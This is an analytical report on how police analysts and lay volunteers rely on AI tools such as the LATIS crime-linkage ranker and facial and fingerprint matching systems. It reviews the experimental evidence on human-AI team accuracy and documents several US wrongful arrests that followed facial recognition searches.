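Researchers from several universities built the NCA's tool, LATIS, with the unit's analysts. The analysts wanted help with searching, but they also wanted to see how the software reached its predictions and to make the final decisions themselves.

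The analyst enters an index offence, and LATIS lists other crimes in order of their predicted probability of being linked to it, from 0 to 1. Beside each probability are five coloured cells, one for each of the main features behind the prediction:

- similarity in how the offender committed the crimes;
- distance between the places;
- time between the crimes;
- difference in the time of day;
- difference in the victims' ages.

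A stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the score. The analyst can compare several crimes at once on a radar plot, a chart with one spoke for each feature.

The analyst can also open a behavioural matrix in a separate window. Each row is a crime and each column is a behaviour, with a coloured cell wherever the behaviour was present. The matrix can have more than a hundred columns. Analysts already made such tables by hand, so LATIS saves them from filling one in. The matrix contains no AI predictions.

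### Six analysts, three crime series

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, July 2026) describes how six volunteer analysts, three of them senior, used LATIS on real crime series. After an online workshop on the tool, they worked at their own secure site, usually for 75 to 120 minutes a session. Four analysts completed all three series and two completed only the first two, for a total of 16 sessions.

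LATIS displayed only the 20 highest-ranked crimes, partly because analysts said they normally look at a small group from the top of a list. The study used only series in which at least one of the 20 was truly linked to the index offence. Neither the analysts nor the researchers running the sessions were told this.

An eye tracker recorded where the analysts looked on the LATIS screen, and the software logged each time they opened the matrix. Two observers took notes, and the analysts filled in questionnaires after every session.

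The analysts looked most often at the case identifier, the reference number they needed to find a crime in their other systems. They were using the list to decide which records to read, as the researchers had hoped. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of behaviour, the two features they knew best. They stopped looking at the probabilities partway down the list but kept checking distance and behaviour for lower-ranked crimes, so a low score didn't entirely stop them from considering a crime.

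The analysts rated LATIS highly for being easy to use and learn, but disagreed about how useful it was, particularly about whether it made them more productive. Three wanted to hide columns in the matrix that didn't interest them. Another wanted to mark crimes already considered, which would help when switching between screens.

The analysts also noticed that the radar plot was showing incorrect data and told the researchers, who had to discard their results on it. Nobody had planted this error, so catching it is better evidence of attention than finding a time loop in a draft police report. But the paper doesn't report how many analysts noticed, how long it took them, or whether the wrong values influenced anyone first. The error may have been easier to spot because the plot showed the same five features as the ranked list. A wrong probability would have been harder to detect.

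### One analyst almost stopped opening the matrix

Analysts opened the matrix at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. In 260 of the 279 openings, they compared the index offence with just one other crime. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts frequently checked the AI's suggestions against behavioural evidence. That is true of the group, but the individual figures vary enormously:

| Analyst | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
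|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 openings, 6 min | 24 openings, 17 min | 29 openings, 21 min |
| P2 | 19 openings, 8 min | 22 openings, 7 min | 20 openings, 4 min |
| P3 | 29 openings, 78 min | 22 openings, 60 min | 22 openings, 89 min |
| P4 | 4 openings, 47 min | 1 opening, 19 sec | 1 opening, 11 sec |
| P5 | 9 openings, 7 min | 11 openings, 8 min | – |
| P6 | 38 openings, 129 min | 18 openings, 72 min | – |

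Two analysts, P3 and P6, account for 77% of the total time the matrix was open. P4 barely used it after the first session. That could be over-deference, or P4 may have preferred to check the crimes in other databases, which the eye tracker didn't record. The times are also only a rough guide to reading time. P6's matrix was open for 129 minutes in the first session, longer than most entire sessions, so it was probably often open while P6 was looking at something else.

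The average opening lasted 2.5 minutes in the first session, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues suggest that openings became shorter because the first index offence was more complex and because the analysts were getting used to LATIS. Growing trust could also have shortened them. All the analysts worked through the series in the same order, so the data can't separate these explanations.

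The average opening was slightly shorter in the third session than in the second because P5 and P6 were absent. P6 tended to keep the matrix open for a long time, and in a group this small, one absence can shift the average. Among the four analysts who attended all three sessions, the average opening went from 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6.

### Did the analysts find the linked crimes?

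The paper doesn't report whether the analysts correctly identified the linked crimes. The researchers knew of at least one true link in each list, so they could have counted how often analysts picked it out and how often they accepted a false one. Without those counts, readers can't calculate over-deference, under-deference or team accuracy, because how often an analyst opened the matrix doesn't show whether their conclusion was right.

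The study also had no comparison group working without LATIS, so it can't show whether the tool made anyone faster or more accurate. The six participants were volunteers, who may be more interested in the tool or more careful than their colleagues, and they knew that two researchers were watching them. Several members of the research team had helped to develop LATIS, and the NCA contributed funding. These arrangements are reasonable for a usability study, which is meant to help developers improve a tool, but they make the study weak evidence that LATIS works.

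Every list contained a true link, so analysts were never tested on the hardest judgement, which is recognising that none of the listed crimes is linked. In real work, an offender may have committed only one crime in the database, or the linked crime may be ranked 400th. LATIS will still rank a crime first, even when none of the 20 on the list is a match. Ranked fingerprint lists create the same temptation to choose the closest candidate when none matches.

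A better trial could use closed cases in which DNA had established which crimes were linked. Only half of the lists would contain a true link. Analysts would work on some cases with LATIS and others without it, in random order, and the researchers would count correct, false and missed links. The NCA already has the cases and the analysts, though taking specialists away from live investigations for long enough would be expensive.

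*Linkage Analysis in Cases of Serial Burglary* measured how accurately students, police professionals and a logistic regression model decided which burglaries had the same offender. The model did best, and the students did better than the professionals. This may not hold for the NCA's analysts, who work on sexual assaults and may have more relevant experience than those professionals. Still, the result is a good reason to measure experts' accuracy instead of assuming it.

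### What another group of investigators asked for

In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators from three teams in an unnamed UK agency to find out what the investigators would need from an AI system still in development. The paper omits the type of crime and what the system does for confidentiality.

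The investigators were short of time and had enormous amounts of distressing material to examine. One still said it would be better for the system to take longer and be more accurate. This person used "accurate" to mean understanding context as a human would, a much higher standard than a good AUC. Another recalled an earlier tool that identified things correctly but also produced many false positives.

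The analysts asked for a summary of the reasons for each output, a confidence score, and a warning when the system's output was uncertain. They expected people to check its results and wanted to be able to make decisions without it. Some were willing to spend time explaining their corrections so that the system could learn from them.

These are sensible requests, but the interviews only show what investigators said they wanted before they had the system, not how they would use it. Several participants also thought that explanations and confidence scores would help them trust it, but more trust is an improvement only when the output is right. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed the AI's advice more when they saw that two assessments agreed, even when the advice was wrong. The coloured cells in LATIS could have a similar effect, which the NCA study didn't test.

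### Time, expertise and independent evidence

The NCA analysts had time to check, spending over an hour on a list of 20 crimes. An officer finishing reports at the end of a shift may have only a few minutes for each. In Mykolas Romeris University's *Can artificial intelligence help catch serial criminals?* (2025), Jessica Woodhams, who leads the research, hopes that LATIS will let crime linkage units analyse more cases more quickly. If managers respond by setting higher targets, analysts could lose the time they need to check carefully.

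The analysts' expertise helped them know what to look for, including which behaviours were unusual. They were also used to justifying links in writing to an investigating officer. That duty probably helps, since a computer's score of 0.9 is a poor justification for a link.

The evidence analysts could check was not fully independent of the model's predictions, because both the matrix and the predictions rely on behaviours that crime indexers coded into the database. If an indexer missed that an attacker had used a knife, the matrix and the prediction would both be wrong but consistent with each other. The National Crime Agency's *Crime Indexer* warns that coding errors could prevent analysts from identifying linked cases. In the version of the data that Zhan and colleagues used, a zero can mean either that a behaviour didn't happen or that nobody recorded it.

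The case identifier may therefore be more useful than the matrix, because an analyst can use it to find the victim's own account and learn about the knife.

None of this helps with crimes that never enter the database. *The Incidence and Characteristics of U.K. Stranger Sex Offenses* explains that the unit leaves out cases that lack enough detail, for example when the victim remembers little or doesn't want to take part. LATIS can't rank those crimes, and an analyst checking its list won't know they are missing.

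The developers want to extend the software to burglary, robbery and vehicle crime. The College of Policing notes that forces rarely make full use of crime linkage outside serious sexual assault and major crime, because preparing and analysing the information takes so much work. Automation could make it practical for common crimes, but a force that can't spare an analyst for an hour per burglary will get the ranked list without the checking that the NCA's specialists gave it.

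## Face and fingerprint matching experiments

The NCA study recorded how analysts used LATIS but not how often they were right. Researchers who study face and fingerprint matching can measure both, because they know which images come from the same person. This makes matching the best-measured case of people working with police AI. Researchers can show the same pairs of faces to people, to an algorithm, and to people who see the algorithm's answers, then compare the three scores.

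### Comparing two images and searching a database

Face recognition software has two uses. In a one-to-one comparison, it assesses whether two images show the same person, as a passport gate does. In a search, it compares one image, such as a frame of CCTV footage, with every face in a database and returns a ranked list of possible matches, called a candidate list.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes how facial recognition software compares faces. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a match. With a higher threshold, it makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

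A database search is far more likely to produce a false match than a comparison of two photographs. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. An officer who compares a suspect with a single photograph will almost never see this error, but a search of a million strangers will produce about ten false matches, all of them people who resemble the person in the image.

Searching a large fingerprint database can also turn up a very similar print from the wrong person. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the investigation to an American lawyer. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that investigators could find such a close match only because the system searched tens of millions of prints.

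People are bad at matching faces they don't know. Carragher and Hancock cite error rates of 10–20% with good photographs and above 30% with more realistic ones. The best algorithms now outperform all but the very best people.

### What a label does to a judgement

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland to compare 12 pairs of faces on paper. They analysed 343 sets of answers, leaving out people who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person.

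Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that a computer or another human had already made that judgment. The labels were right half the time.

| | Label "same person" | No label | Label "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "same" when it was the same person | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| Said "same" when they were different people | 25% | 19% | 17% |
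| Overall accuracy | 73% | 75% | 75% |

The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance people demanded before saying "same". Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each pair gives the viewer some impression of resemblance, and that the viewer says "same" when the impression passes a personal threshold. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and *F* the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

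**sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)**

**threshold: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]**

A higher *d′* means people are better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. A higher *c* means they need to see more resemblance before they say "same".

Sensitivity was 1.24 after a "same" label and 1.38 after a "different" label, a difference that could easily be chance. The threshold moved from 0.05 to 0.27, too much to attribute to chance. The volunteers could apparently tell faces apart equally well after either label, but a "same" label made them accept weaker evidence of a match. Howard and colleagues describe the shift in threshold as a full step on the rating scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match. The average rating moved by 0.39 of a point.

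Labels from a computer and from a human had almost identical effects, although 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, compared with only 8% of those asked about computers. How much people say they trust a source is again a poor guide to how much it influences them.

The labels affected volunteers' judgments even though overall accuracy stayed steady. On average across the table, volunteers judged about 77.5% of pairs correctly when the label was right and 70.5% when it was wrong. The labels were right half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

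*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Lancaster University experiment on a different task. The 295 participants, recruited online, judged whether each of 80 faces was a real person or an AI-made image, rather than matching identities. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from an AI or from humans, which was right for exactly half of the faces. Participants were 66% accurate with AI guidance and 67% accurate with human guidance, and the difference was not significant.

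On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance (76%) and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones (43%). Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more often when it was useful. The numbers don't really support this. People in an earlier study, who had no guidance, were right 67% of the time. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would still agree with 67% of the correct guidance and 33% of the incorrect guidance. Participants exceeded those rates by about 9 percentage points for correct guidance and 10 for incorrect guidance, which suggests that they could hardly tell one from the other.

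Among participants who had AI guidance, those with more positive views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. The researchers found no such link among participants who had human guidance, but they didn't directly test whether the link differed between the two groups.

Poor viewing conditions seem to increase an algorithm's influence on people. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect when people are rushed. A busy officer with a blurred CCTV image has both a poor view and little time.

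### Overruling a system that is nearly always right

Labels that are right half the time are useful for measuring influence, but no police force would buy a system that inaccurate. Carragher and Hancock tested more realistic labels in five experiments with members of the British public, recruited online and paid £2.50 each. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a simulated face recognition system's answer on the screen. The researchers told them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. Control groups saw a message that the system was offline, and did not improve.

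The simulation used a real algorithm's results. That algorithm had made no mistakes on the 168 pairs, so the researchers had to invent some. In most of the experiments, they did this by reversing its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold.

| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "same" or "different" | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Also gives a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
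| Accuracy disclosed to participants | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errs on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errs on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every group improved by about seven to ten points but still did worse than the system would have done alone. Adding a similarity score or disclosing the system's accuracy made no significant difference.

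Most of the shortfall came from people rejecting correct advice. In the first experiment, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, while people using it were wrong on about 14. At most two of those errors came from accepting wrong advice, so at least 12 came from rejecting correct advice, even though the researchers had told participants exactly how accurate the system was. By the formula for team accuracy, participants would have had to be more than 41 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice to be more accurate than the system.

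They also missed the system's errors. When it gave a wrong answer, their accuracy was on average 5 points lower on same-person pairs and 15 points lower on different-person pairs than that of participants who judged those pairs unaided. These two averages are rough because together they cover only four pairs.

The experiment with easy errors is the most worrying for human review, because one of the main reasons for having people check a system's answers is to catch mistakes that are obvious to a human. The researchers put the system's mistakes on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Participants' accuracy on these easy pairs fell when the system got them wrong, and people with the system still did worse than the system alone. The researchers had expected participants to spot these mistakes, accept the system's help on the hard pairs and beat it.

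Carragher and Hancock also tested a system that was right only 54.8% of the time. People's accuracy stayed about the same when they used it, even when nobody had told them how bad it was. The researchers see this as an encouraging sign that people don't follow a system uncritically, and they may be right. But the overall accuracy of Howard's volunteers also held steady, even though the labels pushed their individual answers in both directions. When advice is barely better than chance, its helpful and harmful effects would nearly cancel out, so we can't tell from overall accuracy whether people ignored it.

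Pearson and colleagues point to later research in which people who thought well of a face recognition system improved more when they used it. In that experiment, 160 lay participants used a simulated system that was right 95% of the time, and their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. The median gain was 10 percentage points among the 130 who said they trusted the system and about 6 among the 30 who didn't.

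However, the trusting participants were worse at catching the system's mistakes. On pairs where the system was wrong, they gave the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 67% for those who distrusted it. Without the system, both groups had been right on about 78% of such pairs. Trust therefore made participants more likely to accept the system's advice, whether right or wrong, and the trusting group did better overall because the system was rarely wrong.

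Participants' confidence in their own ability to match faces had no significant relationship with their accuracy, so a force that wants good reviewers would have to test them rather than ask them how good they are. Fifteen of the 160 participants judged every pair correctly with the system's help. They tended to be good at matching faces to begin with, but each judged only 40 aided pairs, two with wrong advice, so some were probably lucky.

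### Position on a candidate list

A search adds another cue, the order in which it lists the candidates. Dror and Wertheim tested the effect of this order on 23 working fingerprint examiners, who received the lists through their normal casework software and didn't know they were in a study.

The researchers took 160 marks of low or medium quality, like those from crime scenes, and made lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints for each. Most lists had no true match, as in real casework. In the others, the researchers put the match first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, judging each candidate to be a match, a non-match or inconclusive. Different examiners saw the same mark with the match in different places, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the print.

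A print's position in the list affected how often examiners missed a true match, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. Their false matches were more likely to involve prints near the top, even when the correct print was further down the same list. Changing the similarity scores beside the prints had no such effect.

It is reasonable to favour the top of a list, since a good system usually puts the true match there, although the experiment deliberately removed that pattern. But the examiner's job is to report what they see in the ridges. If the ranking has already influenced the examiner's opinion, a detective who hears that the system ranked a print first and that an examiner matched it will count the ranking twice.

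Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, ran a similar experiment with faces. They recruited 149 American adults online and gave them two searches, each with an image of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber.

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at an average of 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. Yet the scores had no effect on whom they chose. About three-quarters of participants named one of the innocent men, and their choices split almost equally among the three.

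In the other search, each candidate came with a random biographical detail. Of the 84 people who named someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% a man who had been in prison when the robbery happened, and 23% a man who had served in the Coast Guard.

These results call for caution. The face with the score of 98 always came first, so its higher ratings could reflect its position. The search with scores showed only white men, and the search with biographies showed only black men. Most participants were white, so race could explain why only the biographies affected choices. Only 21 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check.

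The rate of false choices is still high, which fits other evidence on searches. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues that used a commercial system to find the eight closest faces in a database of millions. Participants picked out the right person only 45% of the time when that person was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list only 45% of the time when the person was absent.

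Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include added faces of people who are certainly innocent, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one has definitely made a mistake, so a force could estimate its rate of false identifications from live cases. These mistakes would be the kind that the force needs to catch, unlike the time loops that Axon plants in draft reports.

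### Volunteers and trained examiners

The fingerprint examiners were professionals doing what they thought was ordinary work. Nearly all the other participants were members of the public with little training and nothing at stake. These differences probably affect the size of the errors more than their direction.

Matching faces for a living doesn't necessarily make someone good at it. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, with individual officers' accuracy ranging from 57% to 95%. In the study by White and colleagues, passport officers who used face recognition every day made errors on more than half of the lists, as did students. Specialist facial examiners do better. Stewart and Kukucka cite average error rates of around 30% for professionals on simulated searches, and some evidence that professionals are more cautious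 than novices about declaring a match. Professionals may also have weeks to examine an image, whereas most of Howard's volunteers finished the task in 15 minutes.

But many people who use face recognition in investigations aren't specialists. According to US government figures cited by Stewart and Kukucka, only 5% of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training, and untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Lay volunteers may be a fair comparison for these users.

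Expertise may also improve accuracy without reducing bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment at a mock crime scene in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as students.

Another difference is that half of the pairs in the one-to-one experiments showed the same person, which is seldom true in practice. Impostors are rare at passport gates. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that the technology helps people detect such rare mismatches but can also bias them. In a police search, matches are the rare cases, because almost everyone on a candidate list is innocent, and often everyone is. A reviewer who is too ready to say "same" will therefore make more false matches in casework than a test with equal numbers of matches and mismatches would suggest.

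### When people and AI do better together

These experiments fit the wider pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that Mishra and colleagues cite. The review pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI pair with the person alone and with whichever of the two did better alone.

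To combine tests with different scoring systems, the researchers divided each difference in average scores by the standard deviation of participants' scores. On this scale, called Hedges' *g*, a value of 1 means that two averages are one standard deviation apart. The human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64, a substantial gain, but scored 0.23 below the better partner alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task:

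| Result of the combination | Compared with the better partner (*g*) |
|---|---|
| When people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| When the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| In tasks that involved choosing an answer | −0.27 |
| In tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but it was significantly better than the result for tasks with a choice of answers.

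The pattern is clear in one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. A good reviewer can also correct many mistakes when the AI is right only 73% of the time.

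Explanations and confidence scores, which police analysts often ask for, made no significant difference on average. But results varied widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict how a particular police tool will perform.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35.

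So the pattern has also held with generative AI. This doesn't add evidence about face matching, which doesn't use generative AI, but it is relevant to the legal assistants and summarising tools that police are adopting. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results on both comparisons. These links may have other causes, because the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways.

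### Combining independent judgements

In nearly all of these experiments, the person saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Carragher and Hancock discuss an alternative called fusion, in which the person judges the pair first and records a rating. Software then combines that rating with the algorithm's similarity score in a weighted average, which can give more weight to whichever has been more accurate in the past. They cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which fusing people's judgements with an algorithm's was more accurate than either alone.

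This works only to the extent that the partners make different mistakes. Suppose two equally good judges each have sensitivity *d′*, and *r* is the correlation between the errors in their impressions of resemblance. Averaging their impressions gives:

**combined sensitivity = *d′* × √(2 / (1 + *r*))**

If two judges are each right 80% of the time alone, and neither leans towards "same" or "different", the average of their judgements is right about 88% of the time when their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0). That falls to about 83% when *r* is 0.5, and to 80% when *r* is 1.

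Showing someone the algorithm's answer first makes their errors more like the algorithm's. Without a label, volunteers in Howard's study said "same" to 70% of same-person pairs and 19% of different-person pairs, so they were about 3.7 times as likely to say "same" when it was true. After a "same" label, the figures were 72% and 25%, which lowers the ratio to 2.9. Part of that drop may be chance, but if it is real, a reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence when the reviewer has already seen the algorithm's match.

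Independent errors help little when one partner is far more accurate than the other. If the partners' errors are unrelated, the best possible weighting of their answers gives a sensitivity of √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their individual sensitivities. In the first of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people had a sensitivity of 1.67 and the system 3.96, so the best combination would reach 4.30. Accuracy would rise from the system's 97.6% to about 98.4%, removing a third of its errors. People who saw the system's answers reached a sensitivity of only 2.34. The 98.4% figure is optimistic because people and the real algorithm tended to find the same pairs difficult.

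Independence is harder to achieve in a search. Some fingerprint examiners want the scores hidden and the candidates shuffled so that the ranking can't influence them. But the algorithm would still have chosen the candidates for their resemblance to the person in the image, so a stranger the algorithm wrongly selects may well look like a match to a careful human too.

Evidence from outside the image is much more independent, because an officer who finds out that a candidate was at work, abroad or in prison at the time learns something the software couldn't get from the faces. But it only helps if the officer uses it. When Stewart and Kukucka put such an alibi on the screen, 22 people still chose the man who had been in prison at the time. The researchers suspect that some of them noticed his imprisonment but not its dates, and took it as a sign of guilt.

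## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

When a police officer trusts a wrong facial recognition result, an innocent person may go to jail. The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 because of a bad facial recognition result, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, but the lawsuits and police records show what officers knew at each stage and what they did next.

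### From a bus camera to a jail cell

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard on a station platform near St. Louis, Missouri, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. Months later, a detective who had run out of other options used facial recognition software to compare a still from a blurry video with more than 250,000 mug shots. The software returned several people who resembled one of the attackers, including Christopher Gatlin, and the detective built a case against him. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reconstructs what happened.

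| Stage | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The still showed a man in a hood and a surgical mask | The software's manual calls for a high-quality image, so the detective could have decided not to search |
| Candidate list | The software returned several lookalikes | The detective could have treated a list from such a poor image as worthless |
| Choice | The detective picked Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the station | He could have asked why a man who owned a truck would have been there |
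| Witness | The guard looked at six photographs and pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer prompted him | The officers could have recorded his first answer and his doubts |
| Charge | The police complaint stated only that Gatlin "has been identified" | A prosecutor or judge could have asked how |
| Jail | Gatlin couldn't pay the $75,000 bond | Prosecutors could have asked for the video of the line-up, which a police report mentioned |

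Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. At a hearing in February 2024, the detective told Gatlin's lawyer that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. The judge watched the video and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

A detective, a witness, a prosecutor and a court each had a chance to stop this case. But anyone who read only the complaint couldn't have known that the identification began with an image of a partly covered face.

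### The right face and the wrong man

A man in Jacksonville, Florida, used the dating app Skout to try to meet someone he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He was writing to an undercover officer, and he sent two photographs, supposedly of himself, that he had copied from the Facebook page of a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

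The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched FACESNXT, a Florida database of about 15 million mug shots and 25 million driver's licence pictures, for matches to the photographs. The search led officers to the assistant manager, and they arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them a baby. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls him Nick and puts his financial loss at $45,000. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived.

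The software seems to have made a correct match, because the man pictured was Nick. The police wrongly assumed that he had also sent the photographs. A second examiner would probably have confirmed the match, but that would not have helped the police find the sender. They needed evidence about the account, such as who had opened it and from which phone.

Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the lead officer relied on AI instead of fully investigating, but did not act dishonestly. Prosecutors kept her off their list of officers with doubtful credibility as witnesses. A spokesperson said the list is generally for dishonesty or an officer's arrest, not mistakes. A defence lawyer who checks the list in a later case therefore won't find this case there.

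The Post describes a similar mistake in Miami. After someone cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque at a bank, the bank's investigator accidentally gave police footage of a different customer, Jason Vernau. Facial recognition correctly identified Vernau, who had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. He spent three days in jail. His lawyer says the police never checked the time of the transaction, which would have revealed the mistake.

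An investigator therefore has to establish whose face is in the image and whether that person committed the crime. Tests of facial recognition measure only how accurately the software identifies the face. Suppose it identifies the person in the image correctly 95% of the time, and that person is the culprit in 80% of cases, whether or not the software is right. The search then leads to the culprit 76% of the time, and perfect software would raise that only to 80%.

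### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photograph on one fake ID through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of pictures copied from the internet. The search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

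West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo detectives, who were investigating similar frauds. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted that the detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance photographs (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it.

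A judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July. She spent more than three months in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota. Her lawyer then obtained bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*. The detective, the prosecutor and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December, and Lipps left jail the next day, 163 days after her arrest.

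It is still unclear whether the software correctly matched the person pictured on the fake ID. If the fraudster had used Lipps's picture, the match was correct and the police drew the wrong conclusion from it, as they did with Nick. If the picture showed someone else, the software returned a lookalike. West Fargo police describe the result as a potential suspect "with similar features", which suggests a lookalike but doesn't settle the question.

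Fargo detectives could have asked which image West Fargo had searched and looked for evidence that Lipps had travelled to North Dakota. They could also have compared her with the woman in the bank footage, whose face, build and tattoos were different, according to the lawsuit described in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. West Fargo police had the same lead but charged nobody over the fraud in their city because they didn't have enough evidence.

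Nobody corrected the mistake quickly after the arrest either. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department when someone was in custody on one of its warrants. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen an email that told North Dakota officers about her arrest on the day it happened. But the search may not explain all 163 days, since Gulf News notes that part of her time in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

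Lipps is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million. She alleges that he sought the warrant without corroborating the facial recognition match, and that no bank witness had identified her, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The city says investigators also used other methods and did not violate her rights, but it acknowledges that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The department adopted a policy in March 2026, after an internal review concluded that the investigation could have been more thorough, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. In early December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss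 Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case.

### 46 innocent people in 100 searches

Even good software often returns an innocent person, because the culprit may not be in the database. In an invented example, police run 100 searches and the software returns a top candidate every time. The culprit is in the database in 60 of the searches, and the top candidate is right in 54 of those. The other 46 searches return an innocent person, 40 of them because the culprit isn't in the database.

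| | Top candidate is the culprit | Top candidate is innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit in the database | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Culprit not in the database | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

A name that the software gives a detective has only a 54% chance of being the culprit's, even though a vendor could truthfully say that the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of searches where the culprit's photo is in the database. Better ranking could remove at most six of the 46 errors. Avoiding the other 40 would require a stricter threshold, which would also reject some true matches.

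A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it is also more likely to contain a close lookalike. The St. Louis detective searched about 250,000 mug shots, the Jacksonville officers searched about 40 million pictures, and West Fargo police searched billions.

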